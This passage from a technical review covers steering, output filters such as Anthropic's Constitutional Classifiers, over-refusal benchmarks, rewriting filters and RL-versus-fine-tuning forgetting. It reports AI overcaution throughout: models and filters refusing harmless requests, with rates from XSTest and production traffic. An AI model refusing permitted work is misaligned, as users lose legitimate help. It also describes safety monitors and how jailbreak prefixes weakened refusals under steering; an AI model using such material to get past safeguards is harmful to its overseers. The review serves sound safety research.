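| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| DREAM | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

On MDLM, the adaptive schedule gave almost the same control as the uniform one, with a perplexity of 59.7 instead of 86.3. Perplexity without steering was 46.0. On SEDD and LLaDA, some of the better fluency came from weaker control. When Zhou and colleagues matched the two schedules on control, the adaptive one had better quality in 82% of comparisons. When they matched on quality, it had better control in only 47%, so its overall advantage is less clear. DREAM was the exception, and every trait there forms in the last quarter of the process. When several traits were steered at once, its fluency fell to 1.34 under the adaptive schedule and 1.69 under the uniform one.

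The timing also affected untargeted traits. On MDLM, uniform steering shifted them by up to 57 percentage points and adaptive steering by up to 33, which is still a large side effect. The schedule depends on the model and the trait but not on the text, so a cheerful review is steered towards cheerfulness as strongly as a gloomy one.

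## Output filtering, resampling and rewriting

An output filter checks the text a model has written, without altering the model's weights, activations or probabilities. If the text passes, the user gets it unchanged, so every filter meets the strictest standard of preservation for the replies it passes. A filter can still do harm by flagging an acceptable reply, making the user wait, or replacing the reply with something worse.

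### What replaces a flagged reply

The simplest filter blocks the reply and shows a fixed message, so a false alarm leaves the user with no answer. A resampling filter asks the model for another draft, so after a false alarm the user usually still gets an acceptable reply, though a different one. With a perfect check, no method that removes every bad reply changes fewer replies than resampling, as proved in the second section. Blocking changes the same replies but shifts the probabilities much further. If the insult-free assistant would write the block message itself once in a million replies, blocking 20% of its output produces a divergence of 2.44 nats, compared with 0.223 for resampling.

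A resampling filter that makes mistakes also changes the proportions of acceptable replies. If it wrongly flags reply y at a rate of f(y), the final probability of y is proportional to

p(y) × [1 − f(y)].

Suppose the filter flags half of the replies that quote an insult to explain why it hurts, and no other acceptable replies. Those explanations become half as common relative to other acceptable replies, even though the filter doesn't edit the replies it passes.

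The table shows results for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies, applied to the assistant from the second section. That assistant's grader gives the short explanation 1.0, the question 0.8, the full explanation 0.6 and the insult 0. "First acceptable of four" stops at the first acceptable draft, or after four drafts if none is acceptable.

| Method | Full explanation | Short explanation | Question | Insult | Average drafts |
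|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| First acceptable of four | 62% | 25% | 12% | 0.2% | 1.25 |
| Best of four | 24% | 59% | 17% | 0.2% | 4 |

Both methods leave the same number of insults, since an insult gets through only if all four drafts contain one. But best-of-four discards 47% of the first drafts that were already acceptable, including two-thirds of the full explanations, and it generates more than three times as many drafts. A developer who wants shorter answers may be happy with that. If the score is pass/fail and ties go to the earliest draft, the two methods return the same reply.

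### Most blocked replies can be fine

Suppose a model writes 100,000 replies and 100 are unacceptable. A filter catches 95% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. It blocks 95 bad replies and about 500 good ones, so 84% of the replies it blocks were fine. As with prompt-level gates, there are so many good replies that even a small error rate among them produces more wrong blocks than correct ones. For most blocks to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag less than about 0.095% of the good replies.

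Most filters score each reply and flag those that reach a threshold, so the developer can choose the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 benign replies and a target of 0.1%, the developer sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Because this threshold depends on only ten replies, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

The rate also depends on which conversations the developer uses to measure it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

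### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built these filters to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A list of rules, called a constitution, describes what to block and what to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model uses the rules to write training examples of both kinds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Constitutional Classifiers* that spelling out the permitted topics is essential for limiting over-refusal.

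Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. An early prototype refused far too much. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, an increase that Anthropic reports was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

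The 2026 system works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple classifier that runs on activations the model has already computed, screens every exchange with almost no extra computation. It sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether to refuse. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, but the system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal, so roughly 109 of every 110 escalated replies passed. A one-stage filter using the same probe would have blocked all of them.

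Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. The "exchange" classifier reads the prompt and the reply together.

| System | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% extra compute and cuts the refusal rate by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table supports the compute claim much better than the refusal claim. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the last-generation system as Cunningham and colleagues measured it, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

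Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of queries were wrongly refused.

Even with an average refusal rate this low, a few users can be refused often. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If 1% of queries concerned laboratory science and all the refusals fell on them, one in 20 of those queries would be refused. The average is also low partly because the target is narrow. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents, but borderline cases would be much more common for a filter aimed at insults or medical advice.

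### Checking a reply before it is finished

A filter that waits for the whole reply delays what the user sees. At 50 tokens per second, the user sees nothing for ten seconds while the model writes a 500-token reply. Many developers therefore check the text as the model writes it and stop the stream if the filter's score gets too high.

The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful. Stopping is irreversible, so one mistakenly high score cuts off the rest of the reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and using a similar running average at inference. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +8, the average is about −1.4, which is below a stopping threshold of zero. Four of the 16 tokens would have to score +8 to stop the reply.

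They also changed how they train the probe. Their training labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin with the same sentence as a harmless one, so ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 50%. Their version gives almost no weight to tokens the probe already scores as harmless, and it heavily penalizes a confident prediction of harm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

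*SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases only text that has passed. For a 25-token sentence at the same speed, the wait is about half a second plus the time for the check. Holding back the text also makes resampling possible, because the user hasn't yet seen the sentence that failed. A filter that streams every token immediately can only stop when a check fails, leaving a fragment on the screen.

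The earlier in a reply a filter checks for harm, the more it relies on prediction. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reached at least 95% of the performance of full-reply checks after reading, on average, the first 18% of a reply. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its filter to forecast the harm in likely continuations instead of waiting for a violation, and reports fewer missed unsafe replies than a comparable method. Forecasts also cause the unnecessary interventions described earlier. If 90% of the continuations of an opening are harmful, a filter that blocks the opening also blocks the 10% that are harmless.

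### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Researchers usually test for false alarms with prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two widely used sets. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000 in ten categories. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) generates prompts that target each model's weaknesses and combines them into a set of 450,000.

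Refusal rates on prompts chosen to provoke refusals don't measure how often ordinary users are refused. If a filter refuses 30% of such prompts but only one real prompt in 1,000 resembles them, those refusals affect 0.03% of traffic. Such prompts are more useful for comparing filters and for finding topics where refusals cluster. In the legal study, prompts that claimed legal authority drew more refusals.

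Measuring the refusals a safeguard adds also requires subtracting those the model makes without it. In a study discussed below, four unmodified models refused 20% to 42% of XSTest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a probe applied partway through generation had near-zero over-refusal on XSTest and seven ordinary benchmarks. A defense that instead trains the model often added refusals at double-digit rates.

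A system that never refuses would get a perfect score on all these tests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, therefore adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. It counts a block by the provider's filter as a refusal, since the researcher gets no answer either way. This works for comparing products, but a developer tuning the filter would have to record its blocks separately.

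### Rewriting only what needs it

Rewriting is meant to keep the useful part of a flawed reply. In *Aligner* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to improve another model's answer, given the question and that answer. They trained it first to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them. When an original answer already met their principles, they left it unchanged in the training data.

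However, training the rewriter to copy good answers doesn't guarantee that it will. Ji and colleagues found that correction was "not a binary decision", because the amount of editing varied with the quality of the original, so even a good answer could receive a few edits. The 7-billion-parameter version improved average helpfulness and harmlessness across 11 models, but on one set of questions it made three models' answers less helpful, by up to 6.6%.

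A rewriter has to reproduce every token of a reply that needs no changes. If it copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time, only 61% of 500-token replies would come out unchanged. The obvious remedy is to call the rewriter only when a filter flags a reply, and to send all other replies straight to the user.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, copying it if it is right and rewriting it if not. The model then continues from the corrected text. This can prevent an early error from spreading, but it also lets an unnecessary edit in the first sentence change everything that follows. *RBCBF*, which backs up to an earlier point and tries again, raises a related concern that repairs made after the fact often sacrifice quality or let the violation recur on prompts that keep pulling the model towards unsafe text.

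### Safety filters from control theory

Engineers who design robots have long used filters that adjust an action instead of rejecting it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) gives the standard form. Let h measure how far the system is from danger, with h ≥ 0 meaning safe. Given a proposed action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimizes

‖u − u₀‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The condition limits how fast the safety margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, much as activation capping does.

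Suppose a car is approaching a wall, h is its distance from the wall in meters, and α = 0.5 per second. At 10 meters, the filter allows speeds up to 5 meters per second, so it doesn't affect a driver going 3. The limit falls to 3 at 6 meters, and from there the filter slows the car, even if the driver was about to brake. The filter can therefore alter a trip that would have ended safely, even though it makes the smallest correction needed at each moment.

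Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, apply this rule to tokens. A classifier scores the text so far, and the filter allows a token only if the new score is at least γ times the old one. The filter removes all other tokens and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. They prove that the result is the permitted distribution closest to the model's original one in KL divergence at that step. With γ = 0.9 and a positivity score of 0.8, the filter removes a token that lowers the score to 0.7, although 0.7 still counts as clearly positive.

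They acknowledge that this can be too cautious, giving the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter that judges one token at a time would stop at "clumsy". Their second version draws blocks of several tokens until K pass, then picks one according to the model's own probabilities. This probably distorts the proportions, because the model already generates likely blocks more often, and weighting them by probability counts that likelihood twice. With many candidates, a block that was twice as likely as another would become four times as likely. Setting K to 1 avoids this because the method becomes ordinary resampling, one block at a time.

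Other attempts intervene inside the model. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a filter that adds a single token to the start of every prompt and adjusts it to keep the output away from toxic text. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) extend that approach so that the text also stays a set distance from the toxicity limit. In 150 simulated runs on a toy transformer with two tokens, neither filter let the toxicity score cross the limit. The new filter increased the median closest distance to the limit from 0.080 to 0.340, but it intervened more strongly. Since the old filter had already kept every run safe, the stronger intervention added only protection against errors and disturbances. Singh and colleagues say their guarantees don't extend to deployed language models.

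Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, tested full-size models. They trained a classifier on activations and, when it classified a token's activation as unsafe, changed the activation just enough to satisfy a similar rule. Combining classifiers for 14 kinds of harm reduced one small model's share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 0.9%. The table shows how the method affected XSTest refusals and accuracy on GSM8K math problems in a separate test.

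| Model | XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

Over-refusal rose slightly on all four models. The smallest model also lost accuracy in math, but the cause may be something the set-ups share, because three other steering methods lowered its accuracy to about the same level, as did BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength. Raising the strength to 100 times the usual setting clearly damaged the same model. It refused 77% of XSTest prompts, and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

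The training labels may cause some of these false alarms. Tran and colleagues label every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe, including any harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues designed their training to avoid this problem.

For an AI agent, refusing can itself be dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose controller declines to act as the car approaches an obstacle. The paper's filter, ReGuard, predicts whether a proposed action would make an accident unavoidable and, if so, replaces it with the action it rates safest, which needn't be the one closest to the proposal.

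In a driving simulation, ReGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of safe actions, while GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, flagged 94%. But ReGuard recognized only 56% of unsafe actions. In another test, ReGuard advised two simulated drivers. It intervened on 62% of steps with the first and 72% with the second, who heeded only urgent warnings. These rates are a poor measure of false alarms, because the drivers failed 55% and 68% of the time without help and so needed frequent correction.

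### When few drafts pass

A filter doesn't change the model, so the model still writes insults at the same rate, and any the filter misses reach the user. If the output is an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the filter has to check it before it takes effect.

Resampling can also require many drafts when acceptable ones are rare for some prompts, even if the average pass rate is high. Suppose a model always gives an acceptable reply to 80% of prompts but does so only 1% of the time for the other 20%, which therefore need 100 drafts each on average. The overall pass rate is about 80%, which would mean about 1.25 drafts per prompt if every prompt had that rate. The actual average is 20.8, and nearly all of those drafts go to the difficult prompts.

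Developers therefore cap the number of attempts. With a cap of ten, the difficult prompts would get a clean reply less than 10% of the time and a block message otherwise. A harmless prompt also ends in a block message if the filter flags any discussion of its topic. For example, someone who asks why a particular insult hurts may need a reply that quotes it. If the filter flags every draft that does so, the assistant will discard ten good answers.

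## Side effects that ordinary benign tests miss

A benchmark misses changes that its questions don't test. A multiple-choice test scores only one letter from each reply. If the right letter leads the others by three logits, a steering vector that shrinks that lead by half a logit leaves the score unchanged, but the same vector could make longer replies blunter or less cautious. An assistant steered away from insults could keep its scores on tax and Python questions but stop telling users when their plans are bad.

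In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards and away from seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj chose settings that kept the likely loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 percentage points, froze them, and then ran tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on grade-school math fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The math test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of 56 cases, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. When Raj asked for written replies, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to stop, a fault that multiple-choice questions can't reveal. With steering against refusal, it was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts.

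### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé call steering specific if it changes only its target, and they test this in three ways. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves behavior closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it preserves that related behavior under changed conditions too. For example, when the target is less over-refusal, control specificity requires the model to keep refusing harmful requests, and robust specificity requires it to do so even after a jailbreak prefix, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

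The experiments tested five steering methods on four models. The table shows results for the most common method, which subtracts one average activation from another. Each cell gives the score before and after steering. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Math (GSM8K) | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak prefix |
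|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 45% → 50% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 19% → 18% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 31% → 32% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 0% → 0% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General abilities mostly held. Goyal and Daumé report that even the 7-point drop on MMLU was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that nothing was lost. Gemma's math score could not have fallen, because the model ignored the required answer format and started at zero. (More lenient grading also found little difference.)

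Safety on plain harmful requests was also mostly preserved, dropping significantly in 4 of the 20 combinations of method and model. With a jailbreak prefix, safety fell in all 20, by 5 to 30 points. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples used to build the vectors made little difference.

The last two columns differ partly because of the starting scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering divided the odds of a safe reply by 2.4 on plain requests and by 3.3 on prefixed ones. These shifts are similar, but the first barely changes the percentage of safe replies because nearly every reply to a plain request was safe before steering. The same is true of Llama 3.2 3B, but on Qwen and Gemma the damage was concentrated in the prefixed requests. The researchers also chose the steering strength partly by how well each model kept refusing plain harmful requests, so that test had already influenced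 the settings.

Steering against hallucination produced the same pattern. It was meant to make models answer from a supplied passage even when the passage contradicted what they had learned in training, and it raised accuracy on such questions by 8 to 27 points. Without any passage, the change in accuracy ranged from −7 to +5 points. But when the passage was on the right topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in every combination. Qwen's score with the most common method dropped from 25% to 4%. The vectors had made the models rely on the passage whether or not it contained the answer.

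*Steering Externalities* likewise finds that steering for harmless aims, such as better reasoning or well-structured output, can weaken a model's safety behavior.

### Measuring every behavior against every other

Testing related behaviors catches side effects only if the developer guesses which ones to test. Ong and colleagues instead steered one behavior at a time and scored the replies on all 67 behaviors in their list, from empathy to making minimal changes to code. The scores form a cross-effect matrix, in which each row shows how steering one behavior shifted the others.

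Strong steering can make a model babble, so the researchers first found the widest range of strengths at which every sampled reply passed a perplexity check and a repetition check. For each of 96 prompts, they then generated four replies at each of five strengths in that range. The prompts included ambiguous requests, buggy code and angry customers, because a behavior can change only if it has a chance to appear. Another language model scored the replies, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a line to each prompt's scores as the strength increased, then multiplied the average slope by the width of the range to get the effect. Nearly all these effects therefore occurred at strengths that an ordinary fluency check would allow.

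To separate real effects from noise, they compared each average slope with its variation across prompts. They tested 3,432 effects on Gemma-3-4B, so a simple 5% threshold would have flagged about 170 even if steering had done nothing. They instead used a stricter procedure that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged effects below 5%. It flagged 1,124 effects on Gemma-3-4B, a third of the total, and about half of the effects on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The effects ranked similarly in matrices built from separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

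Steering one behavior shifted 22 to 33 others on average. The typical flagged effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points between the strongest steering away from a behavior and the strongest steering towards it, so the change from no steering to either end is about half that. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering towards clearer explanations of policy, for example, raised the score for initiative by more than a point on Gemma-3-4B.

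The scores are the weakest part of the evidence. A second language model largely agreed with the first model's scores, but when one of the researchers rated replies without seeing them, the researcher's rankings matched the model's well on only 4 of 15 behaviors.

### Predicting side effects

Checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions is a poor way to predict side effects. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several adjustments. One reason is that two traits can affect each other in opposite ways. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any similarity measure has the same value in both cases, so it must mispredict one of them. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction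 also failed to predict its effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

Their own forecast uses only unsteered replies. From these they learn a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe r for each behavior that estimates its score from the later activations. The forecast effect of a steering vector v on that behavior is

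rᵀWv.

This takes at most about 2,000 ordinary replies, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full matrix.

For vectors left out of the fitting, the predicted ranking of side effects had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for simple similarity. Among the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast sign was correct for 68% to 78%, compared with 66% to 75% for simple similarity and 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The difference in sign accuracy between the forecasts and simple similarity was not significant on any model.

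The forecasts are too weak to replace testing. Testing the half of the effects with the largest forecasts would catch 62% to 69% of the strongest tenth of effects, compared with 50% for a random half. Checking which behaviors other vectors had already shifted most was a better way to find the largest effects.

### Correcting shifts in style and reasoning

Steering can change how a reply reads even when the reply still does its job. In the 424 significant shifts that Adarsh and colleagues found, steering often made text more ambiguous and contradictory. Other changes depended on the model and the target. Formality fell significantly in 46% of tests and rose in 30%. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma, while the use of technical terms rose in some cases and fell in others.

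The researchers tried to undo such shifts with a second vector. To restore formality, they added a vector built in the usual way from unsteered replies that a judge model had scored as either strongly formal or not formal at all. To remove an unwanted trait, they subtracted its vector. They tested this on six features, using replies that steering had moved from one end of a three-point scale to the other.

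The correction restored the original score in 78% of cases. It succeeded 83% of the time when removing a trait and 74% when putting one back. Terminology returned to its original score 86% of the time, formality 83% and depth of reasoning 80%, but repetition only 48%.

Part of the intended effect was lost, with the models' response to the original steering vector falling to 86–89% of its previous strength. Among the successful corrections, 92.8% kept the model's preference between the two test answers, but the figure was only 61% for adding formality to Qwen. A person who read 484 successfully corrected replies found that 74% had no obvious defects and 16% were repetitive. Some of the defects may have come from the original steering.

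The 78% is also a best case. The researchers raised the correction's strength step by step for each reply and stopped as soon as the judge gave the original score. Repeated attempts can succeed by luck: if each had an independent 10% chance, at least one of eight would succeed 57% of the time. The procedure also requires the unsteered reply for comparison. If that reply is acceptable, a developer could send it instead of a corrected one that matches its formality score but not its wording.

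### Does the effect belong to the direction?

When steering changes a model's behavior, the cause may be the chosen direction or a hard push in any direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behavior by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, but a comparison with only the unsteered model would have given a wrong estimate of its size.

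Giving the random vector the same length doesn't make the comparison fair, because some directions disturb the output far more than others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disturbance instead. They adjust the strength of each vector until KL(p‖q) on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. Call this divergence κ. For small steps, the Fisher approximation used by MISVO and FishBack then gives

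change in behavior ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀg / √(vᵀFv),

where g is the direction that raises the behavior score fastest. With κ fixed, the result depends only on how much a direction changes the behavior for the disturbance it causes.

One test compared a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with 320 random directions. None matched the vector's effect, but their average effect was 26.5% as large. Comparing the vector only with no steering would therefore attribute to it some change that random directions also produce. Directions loosely aligned with the vector, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, had 73% of its effect. The comparison with random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but not that only this vector works.

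Another control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the "good" and "bad" labels within each pair of examples. The swaps are meant to remove the vector's meaning while keeping everything else about how the developer made it. But if the differences within all the pairs pointed the same way, the shuffled average would lie along the same line as the original vector. Matching the KL would then restore its strength and produce either the original vector or its reverse.

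A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the original, enough to fail the study's strict test. All four had a similarity above 0.8. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting these similarities alongside the result.

Raj used all three controls at 109 settings, with 20 control vectors of each kind per setting. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls at 96% of settings for controls matched on length, 84% for controls matched on off-target KL, and 72% for controls made with shuffled labels. The controls' average effect was close to zero, unlike in SteerCheck. This may be because Raj steered both towards and away from each behavior and measured movement in the intended direction. A control that raised sycophancy in both cases would count as a gain in one and a loss in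 the other, and the two would cancel out.

Matched controls can't show whether a steering vector produces the intended behavior. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested their sycophancy vectors on pairs of prompts, with the user wrong in one and right in the other. They used two models and two scoring methods. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a developer would normally report. In three of the four, it lowered the score when the user was right, so the model may have learned to disagree rather than to check facts. The format also mattered, since DeepSeek showed no clear loss with correct users when people rated its written replies.

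### A test that looks wider

These studies suggest a procedure that a developer could use for the insult-free assistant:

1. **Separate tuning from testing.** Choose the vector and its strength on one set of prompts, freeze both, and test on another. Of the 24 settings that Raj chose to keep losses within 1 point, only 9 passed the same check on new questions, though small samples may explain some of the failures. Keep the questions about the target separate from those about general capability, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) does.
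2. **Test behavior close to the target, including opposite cases.** The assistant should stop insulting people, but it should still criticize bad code, quote an insult when asked what it means, and disagree with a user who is wrong. Pair each of these prompts with one where praise or agreement is correct.
3. **Change the conditions.** Repeat those tests in other languages, in long conversations, with misleading documents and under adversarial prompts. Include prompts on which the reference model succeeds about half the time, since a score near 0% or 100% can hide a large shift.
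4. **Look beyond the obvious list.** Score written replies on a broad set of behaviors. If that costs too much, start with those that other vectors have shifted most, then add some at random.
5. **Run matched controls.** Apply several random vectors with the same off-target KL, and run the side-effect tests on them as well. If they cause the same side effect, the strength of the steering is a likely cause. If they don't, the chosen direction is.
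6. **Set the largest acceptable loss in advance.** A change that isn't statistically significant may still be too large, so the whole margin of error should lie within the limit. With 67 behaviors, a 5% threshold would produce about three false alarms, so correct for the number of tests.

Verdict flips and noise replay can then reveal changes that the averages hide.

A method whose gate can turn steering off completely needs fewer of these tests, because side effects can occur only in replies that trigger the gate. Ordinary benign prompts may rarely trigger it, so the test set should include harmless prompts that resemble the target.

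## Whether smaller changes preserve more capability

If smaller changes reliably did less damage, a developer could measure how much a model has changed and skip much of the slow testing for side effects. Within a single method, smaller changes usually do less damage. For example, a lower learning rate or a weaker steering vector tends to preserve more of the model's other abilities. Size predicts damage less reliably across methods or tasks, where changes of the same size can have very different effects on those abilities.

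### The evidence from RL's Razor

The best evidence for the claim comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. Separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B learned to do math, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model learned to pick up a can. RL used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty.

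To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Any method forgets less if it learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning and forgetting. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their old abilities, while the supervised models lost much more, especially when the new task was math.

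They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. They took a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, and trained it further on digits alone. An answer counted as correct if it matched the digit in being odd or even, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothes.

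The best predictor of forgetting was KL(p‖q), measured on the new task. On the digit task, a curve fitted to it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the RL and supervised runs lay on the same curve. KL(q‖p) had an R² of 0.93, so the direction of the divergence hardly mattered, although Shenfeld and colleagues write that no alternative approached KL(p‖q). Total variation reached 0.80, and changes in weights or activations only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL(p‖q) was 0.71.

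### Same algorithm, different labels

The correlation alone doesn't show that distance causes forgetting, because more aggressive training could increase both. A more informative experiment kept supervised training but changed the labels.

Suppose the network starts by labeling a picture of a 4 with each of the five even digits 20% of the time. One supervised set-up trained the network to label every even digit 0. That label counts as correct for any even digit, but the probability of 0 has to rise from 20% to 100%, a divergence KL(q‖p) of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Another set-up, which Shenfeld and colleagues call the oracle, used the correct labels with the lowest KL. These labels follow the conditioned distribution from the second section, which removes wrong labels and keeps correct ones in their original proportions. The network in this example already gives only correct labels, so the oracle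 would change nothing.

Supervised training on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL did, and supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as much as RL. Supervised training could therefore do worse than RL, match it or beat it, depending on the labels, so imitation itself did not cause the forgetting. The "always 0" labels and the oracle labels were equally accurate, and differed only in how they treated answers that were already acceptable. Changing those answers damaged the network's ability to recognize clothes.

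Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a pass/fail reward converges to the closest correct model. The proof assumes that the model fits its own filtered answers almost exactly at each round. Ordinary gradient steps favor answers that are already common (see the section on RL), which may be why the oracle could do better.

They ran the oracle test only on the digit task.

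### Rival explanations

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B learned Countdown, an arithmetic game, RL raised its accuracy by 60.4 points with no average loss on other tasks. Supervised training raised it by 25.5 points but lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 36.4 points.

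Their explanation is that the two methods minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. Supervised training minimizes KL(target‖model), which heavily penalizes a model that gives any of the example answers a low probability. Training therefore quickly shifts probability to those answers from old ones. RL minimizes KL(model‖target), a mode-seeking objective that lets the model move one cluster of answers towards the new task and leave the others in place.

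In a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, the supervised objective reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.12, while the RL objective left it almost unchanged. But when the model had only a single curve to move, the RL objective caused slightly more forgetting than the supervised one. With two curves, it also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that RL can preserve old knowledge, but only for a target that explicitly includes the old behavior.

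Mode-seeking could be why RL stays close to the original model, so it is compatible with the distance account. Chen and colleagues trace mode-seeking to training on the model's own current answers. When they had a supervised method collect fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. They trained a vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence, and average forgetting was 10.4 points with supervised training and 2.3 with GRPO. They attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to selective updates, since it skips questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, while supervised training pushes the model towards the example answer every time.

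Shenfeld and colleagues describe this theory in terms of negative examples, the wrong answers that RL makes less likely. They tested that version on the chemistry questions. RL that learned only from correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers resembled supervised training.

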